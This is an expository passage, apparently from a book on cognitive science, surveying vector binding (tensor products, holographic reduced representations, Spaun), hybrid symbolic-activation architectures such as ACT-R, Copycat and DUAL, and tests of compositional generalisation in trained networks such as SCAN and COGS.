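Four levels already require a million units. A fact also occupies a different number of units than its parts do, so "Mary" and "that John loves Mary" can't go into the same slot without an extra convention.

### Keeping the size fixed

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, removed this growth by compressing the grid. His method multiplies a role and a filler of the same length, *n*, then adds the *n*² products along diagonals that wrap round the edges of the grid. The operation is called circular convolution, and its result again has *n* elements:

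*z*ⱼ = Σ *r*ₖ *f*ⱼ₋ₖ,

where the subscripts count round in a circle. If the lover is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and John is (1, 0, 1), the nine products add up to (1.4, 0.8, 0.6). To unbind, the network reverses the order of the role's elements after the first and convolves again. This gives (1.48, 0.96, 1.48). John's first and third features are still the strongest, but his 0 has come back as 0.96.

Three elements are far too few in practice. The noise shrinks as vectors get longer, provided that their elements vary randomly around zero, so Plate uses vectors with hundreds or thousands of elements. The result is still only approximate, so a separate clean-up memory, which stores every possible item, compares each with the result and returns the closest. By Plate's formula, a vector needs about 560 elements to store five pairs and decode them with a 1% chance of any error when there are 1,000 possible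 items. With 100,000 possible items, it needs only about 680. Storing ten pairs instead of five has a larger effect, raising the requirement for 1,000 items to about 1,060.

Plate tested the method with vectors of 512 elements. The vector for Mark is the sum of vectors for "being", "person" and a random identity, scaled to an expected length of 1. "Mark ate the fish" is the sum of a label for eating, Mark bound to the eater's role, and the fish bound to the role of the thing eaten. When Plate asked for the eater, the result had a dot product of 0.62 with Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul. John and Paul scored next highest because people share features. When he asked what John ate in the sentence "John ate", the closest item scored only 0.07, which indicated that the role was empty.

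"Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" also fits into 512 elements. Extracting the eater directly gives Mark a narrow win, with 0.27 against 0.23 for Paul and 0.22 for Luke. A slower method first extracts what hunger caused, cleans up the result to the stored vector for "Mark ate the fish", and then extracts the eater from that vector. Mark's lead over John is then the original 0.62 to 0.47. This works only if the clean-up memory already contains the inner sentence, so a listener who hears a new sentence inside another has to store the inner sentence first or rely on the noisier direct method.

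Circular convolution also ignores order, so the agent of an object and the object of an agent get the same product. Plate notes that this could cause confusion when two instances of a relation are nested inside a third instance of the same relation, but he leaves open whether it would matter in practice. Shuffling the elements of one vector before each convolution avoids the ambiguity.

### Are the constituents really there?

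The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the mark "John", but in the grid for that sentence, no unit or group of units has John's pattern. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) argue that this undermines Smolensky's solution. A classical expression cannot occur unless its parts occur too, so the parts can affect what happens next. Fodor and McLaughlin say the parts of a summed vector are imaginary and so have no effects.

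In the worked example, the six numbers for "John loves Mary" also result from binding (0.6, 0.8, 1.4) to the role (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0.2) to the role (0, 1). The grid alone gives no reason to prefer the analysis into John and Mary over this one or countless others.

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, had already argued, in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that a representation can be compositional in two ways. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains tokens of its parts, as "P & Q" contains "P". Functional compositionality doesn't require this, only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. His example uses a code that Kurt Gödel devised for logical formulas. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The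 numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but both can be recovered by factorising the number. Tensor products are also functionally compositional.

The code represents structure without having it, but it doesn't answer the question about causes. A machine that has to factorise 1944 before it can use the formula works on the 3 and the 5, so it behaves like a classical machine with an extra step. A stronger reply is to show an operation that depends on the structure but never extracts the parts.

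Tensor products allow one. Take each row of the grid and compute

new first = 0.96 × old first + 0.28 × old second

new second = 0.28 × old first − 0.96 × old second.

The row (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, −0.6), the row (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and (1.4, 0.2) stays the same. This turns the grid for "John loves Mary" into the grid for "Mary loves John". The same four weights swap the two people in any sentence of this form, because they turn each role vector into the other and leave the fillers unchanged. Smolensky builds similar operations for strings and trees. For example, one fixed set of weights removes the first item of a string and moves the others up a place.

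This also shows why the other ways of dividing up the six numbers don't matter much. A unit that receives input through weights of 0.6 and 0.8 responds only to the lover's features, so its response would have been different if Mary had been the lover. The weights of the rest of the network therefore determine which analysis is relevant, much as a program's rules determine which marks on a tape count as symbols.

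A classicist might say that a network with such weights has simply implemented a rule for exchanging two arguments. But anyone who says this must count functional structure as classical, and so must drop the complaint about imaginary parts. If classical structure requires actual tokens, the network isn't classical, but it still treats every filler alike. Neither side changed its position much at the time. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky's claim to explain systematicity without a classical architecture, while *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintained that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives the examples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major supporter of the classical view had conceded the point in print by 1994. Smolensky later proposed that the vectors encode classical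 trees that explain thought without causing it. Fodor (1997) rejected this too, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, whose subtitle says that the solution "still" doesn't work.

### From active to passive in one step

The four weights above were derived by algebra. Chalmers used active and passive sentences to test whether a network could learn such an operation. He encoded the sentences with Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network that learns to compress a tree into a fixed-size vector and expand the vector back into the tree.

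Chalmers used a RAAM with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The input holds three items of 13 units each, and backpropagation trains the network to reproduce the input at the output. Because all the information passes through the 13 hidden units, their pattern becomes a compressed code for the three items. That code is the same size as one item, so it can be used as an item in a larger triple. The RAAM encodes "John loves Michael" in one compression, but for "Michael is loved by John" it first compresses the smaller groups of words and then combines the results.

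The second network, which converted all 50 of its test sentences correctly, had 13 units in each of its three layers. It turned the code for an active sentence directly into a code for its passive form, which the RAAM then expanded into words.

The test was easier than it sounds. Each slot had five possible words, so each word appeared in a given slot in about 15 of the 75 training sentences, and the network almost certainly never had to handle a name in a position that was new for that name. All the sentences also had the same form. The network therefore learned to recombine familiar words in familiar places, which is less than a speaker does with a name heard for the first time.

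The RAAM was the weaker part. It had learned all 250 sentences in advance, and when Chalmers trained it on a random sample instead, it generalised only to a limited extent. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes for individual words and reports 100% generalisation with a different choice of codes. That is encouraging for the architecture, but the result depended on a choice made before training. With tensor products, a new filler works in every role automatically, because the same multiplication applies to any vector. A RAAM has to learn its equivalent of multiplication from examples, and what it learns may not extend to a new word.

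### Blends that settle into symbols

Vectors permit states that no symbolic program can have, such as the role of lover holding 0.6 of John and 0.5 of Mary at once. This blend is useful while the evidence is incomplete, but a speaker eventually has to say one name. In 2014 Paul Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis published a theory, now known as Gradient Symbolic Computation, of how a network could get from the blend to a single name.

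Optimisation and quantisation together determine how their network settles. Optimisation moves it towards states that best satisfy the grammar and the evidence, and these states may be blends. Quantisation moves it towards states in which each role has exactly one filler at full strength. Quantisation starts weak and strengthens as processing continues.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let *j* and *m* be the amounts of John and Mary in the role, and suppose that the evidence alone favours *j* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.5. The cost of a state is

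½[(*j* − 0.6)² + (*m* − 0.5)²] + *q*[*j*²(1 − *j*)² + *m*²(1 − *m*)² + (*j*² + *m*² − 1)²].

The first bracket measures the departure from the evidence. The second is zero only if one person is at 1 and the other at 0. The strength of quantisation is *q*. This cost function and its numbers are only an illustration.

| State | Cost when *q* = 0.5 | Cost when *q* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 John, 0.5 Mary | 0.14 | 1.36 |
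| John only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mary only | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With weak quantisation, the blend scores best of the three. As *q* rises, the blend comes to score worst, and the network moves towards John, for which the evidence was better. In the full theory this movement is partly random, so the network sometimes ends up at Mary instead. In a model of speech, that would produce a slip of the tongue.

The settling networks for ambiguous words also let rivals compete until one remained. Here the rivals compete separately within each role of a tensor product, so the result can be a whole tree. In this theory the process can also stop early and leave a trace of the loser, and speech errors offer some support for this. In 2006 Goldrick and Sheila Blumstein recorded people saying tongue twisters and found that a mistaken "g" in place of "k" kept acoustic traces of the "k". A model that selects a discrete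 symbol before pronouncing it has no obvious source for such traces. But one would also expect them from ordinary cascading activation, in which both sounds partly drive the muscles, so they aren't evidence for this theory alone.

### Spaun

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues gave the largest demonstration of vector binding. Their model, Spaun, consists of 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate in spikes. It takes images of handwritten digits and symbols as input and responds by writing with a simulated arm. It uses one set of connections to perform eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, answering questions about a list and completing a pattern.

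Spaun compresses each image into a vector that Eliasmith calls a semantic pointer, because the model can expand it again to recover details such as the shape of the handwriting. It binds these vectors with Plate's circular convolution. The list 4, 3, 7 becomes

first ⊛ four + second ⊛ three + third ⊛ seven,

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution. To say what came second, Spaun unbinds "second" and cleans up the result. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

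For pattern completion, Spaun receives rows such as 1, 11, 111 and 4, 44, 444, followed by 5, 55 and a blank. Unbinding each item from the next gives a vector for the change between them. Spaun averages these vectors, applies the average to "55" and writes "555". The average acts as a temporary rule, in place of a stored rule about adding a digit, and can apply to a digit that was not in the examples.

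Spaun is good evidence that noisy, spiking neurons can carry out this arithmetic at a useful scale. It is weak evidence about how people acquire such abilities, because its builders computed most of the connection weights in advance and designed the routine for every task. Its vocabulary is also tiny. Eric Crawford, Matthew Gingerich and Eliasmith addressed this limitation in 2016 by encoding the relations among more than 100,000 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a network. Xuan Choo's Spaun 2.0 (2018) increased the number of neurons to 6.6 million and added tasks, including following instructions given as input.

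Engineers have developed the same arithmetic without simulated neurons, under the names "vector symbolic architectures" and "hyperdimensional computing". In 2023 Michael Hersche and colleagues combined it with a trained vision network to solve visual puzzles like those in Raven's intelligence test. The system answered 87.7% of a standard set correctly. Much as in Spaun, the vectors for shapes and colours are learned, but the designers specify how to combine them.

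### What replaces the named node

Smolensky points out that a network with one node per concept and a network with distributed patterns can behave identically if they are linear, meaning that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activities. Converting one into the other only changes the coordinates. The Genghis Khan network was linear, so we could replace its nodes with overlapping patterns, adjust the weights to match, and get the same ranking of warlords. The two versions would still differ in how damage affects them and in what they can learn by adjusting individual links. The equivalence fails once thresholds or competition make a network nonlinear.

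The clearest loss is that vectors are harder to read. A builder can look at a settled network and see that "Q near" is on, or trace a marker's path from "knife" to "weapon". With a vector of 512 numbers, no one can see the fillers or roles without unbinding it, and that requires knowing which roles to try. Vectors are also less precise, because each fact added to a vector makes all the others in it noisier. Plate therefore recommends his vectors for small, cohesive structures and some other memory for long lists.

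A single dot product can compare two encoded sentences, including who did what to whom, without decoding them. Plate found that "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark" but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which contains exactly the same words. Plate's *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations* proposes using this to search a large memory for analogies, where programs need a quick first estimate. The estimate misses some relations that a symbolic search would find at once. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" contains the whole of "Mark ate the fish", but their dot product was 0.02, because binding a fact to a role produces a vector unlike the fact's own.

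Vectors are also easier to learn than typed links. Lange and Dyer had hoped to replace ROBIN's arbitrary signatures with learned patterns that similar concepts would share, and a filler vector is such a pattern. Since both kinds of binding consist of multiplication and addition, backpropagation can pass errors through them and adjust the vectors for a particular task. A link's type, such as "is a", has no gradient because it is discrete.

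Plate's system still needs named nodes for its clean-up memory, which has a separate entry for Mark, John, the fish and every other item the system may have to produce. The vectors encode the structure, but decoding them gives only a noisy, approximate answer. This noisy vector activates each entry in proportion to their similarity, and the most active entry becomes the definite answer. The clean-up memory is therefore a localist layer with graded activation and competition, much like the word nodes in McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading.

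## Rules and programs steered by activation

Vector arithmetic can bind and unbind, but something else must determine the next operation. Spaun's builders designed that sequence by hand for each task, and a settling network whose energy always falls cannot repeat a step. Several hybrids therefore leave the order of steps to symbolic rules or small programs. Continuous numbers determine which of these run, what they work on and how long they take.

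### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R, whose activation equations account for the fan effect, has modules for vision, movement, memory and goals. Each module puts its current result in a buffer, which holds a single chunk. A central set of if-then rules can read and change the buffers but cannot access anything else in the modules. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) assumes that a rule takes about 50 milliseconds to match the buffers, fire and change them, and that only one rule can fire at a time. Much of the processing inside the modules happens in parallel, such as memory's search through many chunks.

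Suppose the goal buffer contains "add 8 and 4, answer unknown". One rule applies to any goal of adding two numbers, and it sends memory a request for a chunk with those numbers. If memory returns "8 + 4 = 12", a second rule copies 12 into the empty slot, and a third starts the hand typing it. The rules have variables in place of numbers, so the same three can add 3 and 5. Activation plays no part in matching the rules. It determines how long memory takes to return the chunk, by the same exponential rule as in the fan experiment, and whether memory returns it at all:

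probability of retrieval = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − *τ*)/*s*))

Here *A* is the chunk's activation, *τ* is a threshold and *s* is the amount of noise, usually about 0.4. Across many models, *F*, the constant that scales the delay, has turned out to be about 0.35 × e^*τ*, so a chunk exactly at the threshold takes 0.35 seconds to retrieve. Four times as much practice over the same period raises activation by 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, which halves the delay. With a threshold of 0 and an invented starting activation, the equations give:

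| Practice | Activation | Chance of retrieval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −0.19 | 38% | 0.42 s |
| 4 units | 0.50 | 78% | 0.21 s |
| 16 units | 1.19 | 95% | 0.11 s |

When retrieval fails, other rules can count up from 8. The result becomes a chunk, and each further calculation strengthens it. Davies (1999), summarising Christian Lebiere's ACT-R model of arithmetic, explains that small sums are easier to retrieve because people practise them more. Sums such as 4 + 4 are faster because the same number appears twice and sends the chunk more activation. Size makes no difference for sums with zero, as one would expect if a single rule handles them all.

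Activation can also explain why wrong answers tend to be close to the right one. ACT-R can optionally retrieve a fact that does not fully match the request, but the mismatch lowers that fact's activation. A request for 8 + 4 may then return "8 + 5 = 13" if noise leaves it more active than the correct fact, and this happens more often with similar sums than with dissimilar ones. If the program used a fixed search order instead of activation, it would still add correctly, but it would no longer predict these errors or the delays.

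The choice between rules depends on a separate number, utility:

utility = *P* × *G* − *C*,

where *P* is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to success, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the rule's cost in time. ACT-R learns *P* and *C* from experience, and noise gives the second-best rule some chance of firing. Suppose retrieval succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 0.3, and counting succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 2. If the goal is worth 10, the utilities are 7.7 and 7.5, and with the usual noise setting ACT-R chooses retrieval about 60% of the time. If the goal is worth 20, they are 15.7 and 17, and it chooses counting 93% of the time. The model therefore takes more care when the answer matters more, although no rule tells it to.

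### Ten days of practice

Peter Pirolli and Anderson published a stronger test of the memory equations in 1985. For ten days, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park", in which each person and each place occurred in either one or three sentences. Anderson and colleagues fit the recognition times with

time = 597 ms + 890 ms × e^(−*A*).

Each of the three content words, including "in", supplies a third of the spreading activation, so having three facts about the person and three about the place multiplies the retrieval part of the time by 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, at every level of practice. Practising a sentence *n* times divides that part by √*n*. A sentence with this many competitors should need a little over four times the practice to be retrieved as fast as a sentence without competitors was at the start. People did pass that point. The fan effect shrank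 in milliseconds but was still substantial on the tenth day.

The predicted and observed times correlate at 0.986. The two fitted numbers, 597 and 890, only shift and stretch the curve, so they cannot affect this correlation. But some of the correlation comes from the large speed-up with practice, which most theories of memory would predict. The more specific success is that one sum of activations accounts for both practice and competition.

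Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the equation for practice. Anderson and Lael Schooler studied how often items recur in people's surroundings and found in 1991 that the equation tracks the odds that an item will be needed again. Lebiere (1999), in *The dynamics of cognition*, reports a similar result for arithmetic, where the parameter values that best fit the human data also made the model perform best. Activation is therefore an estimate of how likely a fact is to be needed, not only a number adjusted to fit reaction times.

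### Copycat's elastic concepts

When ACT-R does addition, the rule that fits the problem already exists. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell designed Copycat, the program that solves letter puzzles, for problems where the hard part is finding the right rule. They write in *The Copycat Project* that almost everyone answers ijl when asked what ijk becomes if abc becomes abd. But the rule "replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged.

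Copycat's long-term memory, the Slipnet, is a network of about 60 concepts, such as the letters, "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite". Activation spreads between them, and deeper, more abstract concepts lose it more slowly. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can replace the other, a substitution Hofstadter and Mitchell call a slippage. A link's label is itself a node in the network. When "opposite" becomes active, every link with that label shrinks, so "successor" moves closer to "predecessor" and "left" to "right". If we relabelled one of these links, it would stop shrinking with the others, so the label has a graded effect on the processing.

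Copycat runs small programs called codelets. Some look for possible relations between letters, some estimate how promising a relation is, and others build it. Each waiting codelet has an urgency, and Copycat picks the next one at random, with probability proportional to urgency. Suppose 60 codelets with an urgency of 1 support one interpretation of the problem and two with an urgency of 20 support another. The next codelet then has a 60% chance of coming from the first group. If Copycat always ran the most urgent codelet, and new urgent ones kept arriving, the 60 would never run.

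In a typical run on ijk, codelets first find that b follows a and c follows b, and build bonds between these letters. Building these bonds activates "successor", which adds codelets that search for more successors and soon find them in ijk. Other codelets build bridges from a to i and from c to k because these letters have the same positions in their strings. Copycat describes the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and answers ijl. Nothing in the problem activates "opposite", so Copycat is very unlikely to read ijk backwards and answer hjk.

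Another number, the temperature, controls how random the choices are. It is high when Copycat has built little structure and falls as consistent structures accumulate. If one letter is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it at a middle temperature. At a high temperature the two chances are nearly equal, and at a low one the codelet almost always chooses the more salient letter. Simulated annealing lowers its temperature on a fixed schedule, whereas Copycat's temperature goes back up when structures break. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter use the string xyz to show why this is useful. The obvious rule fails because z has no successor. Raising the temperature makes it easier to discard the structures behind that rule, and Copycat may then match a with z, reverse both directions and answer wyz.

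### A harder string

If abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become? Most people answer mrrkkk, treating the three j's as one letter. This answer ignores the alphabetical order of abc, which m, r and j do not share. But the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which are in order. If lengths take the place of letters, the last group should grow from 3 to 4, which gives mrrjjjj.

"Length" has only a weak association with "group", so Copycat usually ignores it. Once codelets have built the groups rr and jjj, "group" becomes active, and this can lead other codelets to treat m as a group of one. Activation may then reach "length", and codelets can notice the sequence 1, 2, 3. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, report about 650 runs on this problem, which produced nine different answers. These were the five most frequent, in order:

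| Answer | How Copycat reaches it | Mean final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | replaces the last group's letter | 42 |
| mrrjjk | replaces only the last letter | 52 |
| mrrjjjj | lengthens the last group | 14 |
| mrrjkk | groups only the last two j's | 49 |
| nrrjjj | matches c with m | 40 |

The final temperature measures how well an answer fits the structures behind it. The program produces mrrjjjj far less often than mrrkkk, but mrrjjjj has by far the lowest temperature, so the program distinguishes how obvious an answer is from how coherent it is. This is an attractive feature that few other models of the time share. But the temperature depends on the weight the builders gave each kind of structure, so it is not independent evidence that mrrjjjj is the better answer.

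Copycat's answers only partly match people's. Burns and Holyoak (1994), in *Competing Models of Analogy*, note that for the string kji, the three most common answers are kjh, kjj and lji among both college students and Copycat's runs. For xyz, with xya ruled out, people most often answer wyz, while Copycat most often answers xyd. Mitchell and Hofstadter caution against comparing frequencies too strictly, because they wanted to model flexible thinking in general and left out habits specific to the alphabet.

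Burns and Holyoak also solved these problems without codelets or random choices. Their program, ACME, makes a node for every possible match between two situations and lets the network settle. For kji it built 421 nodes and 4,463 links and settled on kjh. It also found kjl, an answer that some people give but that Copycat has not been reported to give. ACME reached answers other than kjh only when Burns and Holyoak favoured certain matches in advance or deleted part of the problem's description. Settling can therefore reach these answers, but Copycat also offers an explanation of why the answer varies from one attempt to the next.

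Copycat fits the strict definition of a hybrid, since both its labels and its numbers change its answers, although Hofstadter and Mitchell deny that they intended it as one. They justify its named nodes by arguing that a slippage, a jump from one concept to another, requires each concept to have a definite core as well as a "halo" of nearby concepts. They argue that localist networks have cores without halos and that distributed networks have no cores. The second claim is too strong, because Plate's distributed vectors get definite cores from their clean-up memory. But that memory is a layer of named items, which supports Hofstadter and Mitchell's case for named nodes.

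### DUAL's variable speeds

Copycat runs one codelet at a time and relies on chance to divide processing among lines of work. DUAL gets a similar effect without random selection, because the activation of each of its elements, called agents, sets the speed of that agent's symbolic work. Boicho Kokinov, who designed DUAL, calls it hybrid "at the micro level", as opposed to a system with separate symbolic and connectionist modules. Petrov and Kokinov treat activation as a power supply, with an agent's speed proportional to its activation.

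In DUAL, an agent's activation sets the speed of its symbolic work, so changes in activation can redirect a search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents are working on rival solutions and each needs 12 units of work. The first has an activation of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so at those levels they would finish after 15 and 60 steps. After 10 steps, the first has done 8 units and the second 2. New evidence then lowers the first activation to 0.1 and raises the second to 0.9. The first agent now needs 40 more steps but the second needs only about 11, so the second finishes first. No central program has to compare the two solutions or discard one.

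Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that only random choice can give every line of work a fair share. Variable speeds are a counterexample, since the weaker agent keeps working throughout. Randomness can also produce different answers from the same starting point. In DUAL, such differences have to come from the starting activations, which depend on what the system has recently encountered.

AMBR, the model of analogy that Kokinov and Alexander Petrov built on DUAL, combines this with marker passing and settling. Activation spreads from the current problem to agents that represent earlier episodes. Active agents send markers up their "is a" links. If markers from "water" in the problem and "tea" in a memory meet at the concept "liquid", AMBR creates an agent for the hypothesis that water corresponds to tea. Compatible hypotheses then excite one another, and rivals inhibit one another. Markers from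 relevant memories move faster, so their hypotheses form earlier, which gives them an advantage over rivals. Because matching begins before retrieval ends, a good partial match can also bring back more of the same episode. LISA, by contrast, retrieves a story before mapping it.

Kokinov tested the role of context with a problem about heating water in a wooden bowl in a forest. People solved it more often soon after working on a similar problem, and the benefit faded with time, as expected if it came from leftover activation. ACT-R would also predict this fading, because its chunks lose activation over time. The experiment therefore supports graded relevance but provides little evidence about whether symbolic work itself runs at variable speed. A sharper test would be to change the relevance of a memory midway through a problem and measure how long each later step takes.

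### Joined modules

SAL, which David Jilk, Lebiere, Randall O'Reilly and Anderson presented in 2008, keeps symbolic and neural processing further apart. It joins ACT-R to Leabra, O'Reilly's model of how networks in the brain learn. In one demonstration, a Leabra network learned to recognise objects from images, while ACT-R's rules steered a character through a simulated building in search of an object. The network passed each object's name to ACT-R, which treated it like any other chunk.

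SAL's vision network gets symbols from raw input, which Copycat and AMBR cannot do. Copycat, for example, starts with its letters already identified. But the network's continuous values affect ACT-R's rules only through the name the network outputs. A program that returned the same names at the same moments could replace the network without changing ACT-R's behavior. Activation in DUAL could not be replaced this way, because it affects every symbolic step.

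Ron Sun's CLARION gives its two levels more equal roles. The lower level is a neural network that learns from rewards which action to take in which situation. The upper level contains explicit rules, and CLARION combines the two levels' recommendations or chooses between them. When an action from the lower level succeeds, CLARION can turn it into a rule that links the situation to the action. It then widens the rule if it keeps working and narrows it if it fails. Sun and colleagues applied CLARION to a game in which people steer through a minefield, and often become skilled before they can explain how they do it.

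That order is a problem for ACT-R's usual account of skill, in which people start with facts or instructions and turn them into rules. CLARION can learn in either direction. But its rules describe situations using a fixed set of features that the designer chose, so it can discover which features matter but can't invent new ones.

Wermter and Sun call this mixing of levels "horizontal" hybridisation. The "vertical" alternative requires every symbolic process to be built from neural parts. They concede that the vertical kind is more attractive to neuroscientists, but defend the horizontal kind as a practical way to build large systems before anyone knows how to build them entirely from neural parts.

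### What the builder still supplies

All these systems adjust activation automatically, but mostly over structures that a person provided. ACT-R learns the strength of its chunks and the utility of its rules, and it can merge two rules that often fire in succession. Someone still has to write the first rules for a task and choose the slots in the chunks. Copycat learns even less. Its links return to their original lengths after every run, and it never adds a concept. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave "opposite" a high depth because they had seen that such concepts often matter in these puzzles, so some of the program's apparent insight comes from them.

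In *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, Huang (2018) suggests that a program might learn the Slipnet through reinforcement learning, but found no way to avoid a workspace designed only for letters. At a workshop, Mitchell was asked whether a program could learn the concept network. She suggested methods that search for programs automatically, but said these were still limited and needed extensive search, according to the report *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021).

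Language models have since solved such puzzles without a hand-built Slipnet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and people on letter strings from a shuffled alphabet, in which a letter's successor was one or two places further on. GPT-4 alone did worse than people, but about as well once it could write and run code. When it was right, it described the rule correctly, and many of its wrong answers followed a different but valid rule. Here a trained network works out what to do and a symbolic program carries out the exact steps, which reverses the division of labour in ACT-R.

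## Tests of compositional generalisation in trained networks

A programmer who gives ACT-R a rule for addition knows that the rule will apply to numbers nobody has tried. A trained network has to learn its rules from examples, so researchers test it on cases it was not trained on. How much the result shows about generalisation depends on how much those cases differ from the training examples. Chalmers's test with passive sentences, for example, almost certainly used only familiar words in familiar positions.

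### Degrees of novelty

Hadley (1992) distinguished three degrees of systematicity in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* and developed them further in a 1994 paper. A weakly systematic network can process a new sentence only if each of its words has already appeared in the same position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic network can also do this inside an embedded clause. It can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" if "Tom" has been the object of a simple sentence. A strongly systematic network can process a word in a position where that word never appeared in training.

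Hadley argued that even young children are strongly systematic. A girl at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says, "Here, this is an otter." Soon afterwards the girl may say that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

The networks he examined had shown much less. In 1990 Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network to work out who did what to whom in sentences built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs. It trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences and interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be new in that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely with a random choice of test sentences. The score is therefore evidence only of weak systematicity. Connectionists later described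 a network that could interpret words in new positions, but such results proved difficult to get.

### The number seven

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that a large class of networks cannot learn a certain simple generalisation. Told that 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, people would say that 7 goes with 7. But the examples also fit a rule that leaves even numbers unchanged and subtracts 1 from odd ones, which gives 6.

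A small network trained with the delta rule to copy four-digit binary numbers can fail on a number it hasn't seen. Suppose the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and all its weights start at 0. The training numbers are 0010, 0100, 0110 and 1000, so the last digit is always 0. The delta rule changes a weight only when the sending unit is active, so the weights from the last input unit never change. The last output unit stays off because it never makes an error during training. The network learns to copy the other three digits, so when it receives 0111 (7), it returns 0110 (6).

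A builder could set the missing weight to 1 by hand, and the network would then copy every number. Marcus argued that training won't find that weight. Each output unit learns from its own errors, so what the network learns about three digits does not carry over to the fourth. He concluded that such networks cannot extend a universal rule beyond their "training space" and might need an architecture with variables to do so. SHRUTI's architecture has variables, since its role nodes accept any filler that fires at the right moment.

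The coding determines how serious the problem is. If one unit represented every number by its level of activation, a single weight of 1 would fit all four examples and also return 7. But words do not lie along a scale. Someone who hears the new name "Dweezil" as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as an object, but a network with a separate output unit for each name has not been trained to turn on the unit for "Dweezil".

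### Jump twice

Lake and Baroni asked these questions about the networks that engineers used for translation. Their *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The results depended on which commands Lake and Baroni held out for testing. The networks were almost perfect on randomly chosen test commands. They did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts. They also did very poorly on commands such as "jump twice" when training had included "jump" only on its own, even though it had also included "walk twice" and "look twice".

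Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply Hadley's scale to these tests. They suspect the random test requires only weak systematicity. Even when Lake and Baroni held back 98% of the commands, the test commands without an "and" had occurred in training about eight times on average. The "jump" test is closer to the otter example, because it puts a word in positions that are new for it.

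It may also be unfair. A network represents each word by a vector that it adjusts during training, and one bare command gives it little chance to learn how the vector for "jump" should interact with other words. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested new combinations of words that the networks had already learned well. One test held back every command containing "around right", while training included "around left" and many other uses of "right". A network that had learned the symmetry between left and right would have no difficulty. The networks generalised more often than before, but João Loula, Baroni and Lake still concluded that the networks had not learned the language compositionally. In 2019 Roberto Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, a different design, did better on SCAN, but that their errors followed no pattern, whereas a network that had learned some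 rules and not others should have failed consistently on the ones it lacked.

Both high and low scores on these tests can mislead. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the SCAN task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well in reverse. Vegner and colleagues describe COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Other researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed the variable numbering, without changing any meanings. The same models then did much better on unfamiliar sentence structures, so some of their earlier failures came from the notation.

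### Words whose meanings keep changing

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the network's training without changing its design. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its task was to translate invented words into rows of coloured discs.

In one version of the language, "dax" means a red disc, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions:

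- "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

These combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

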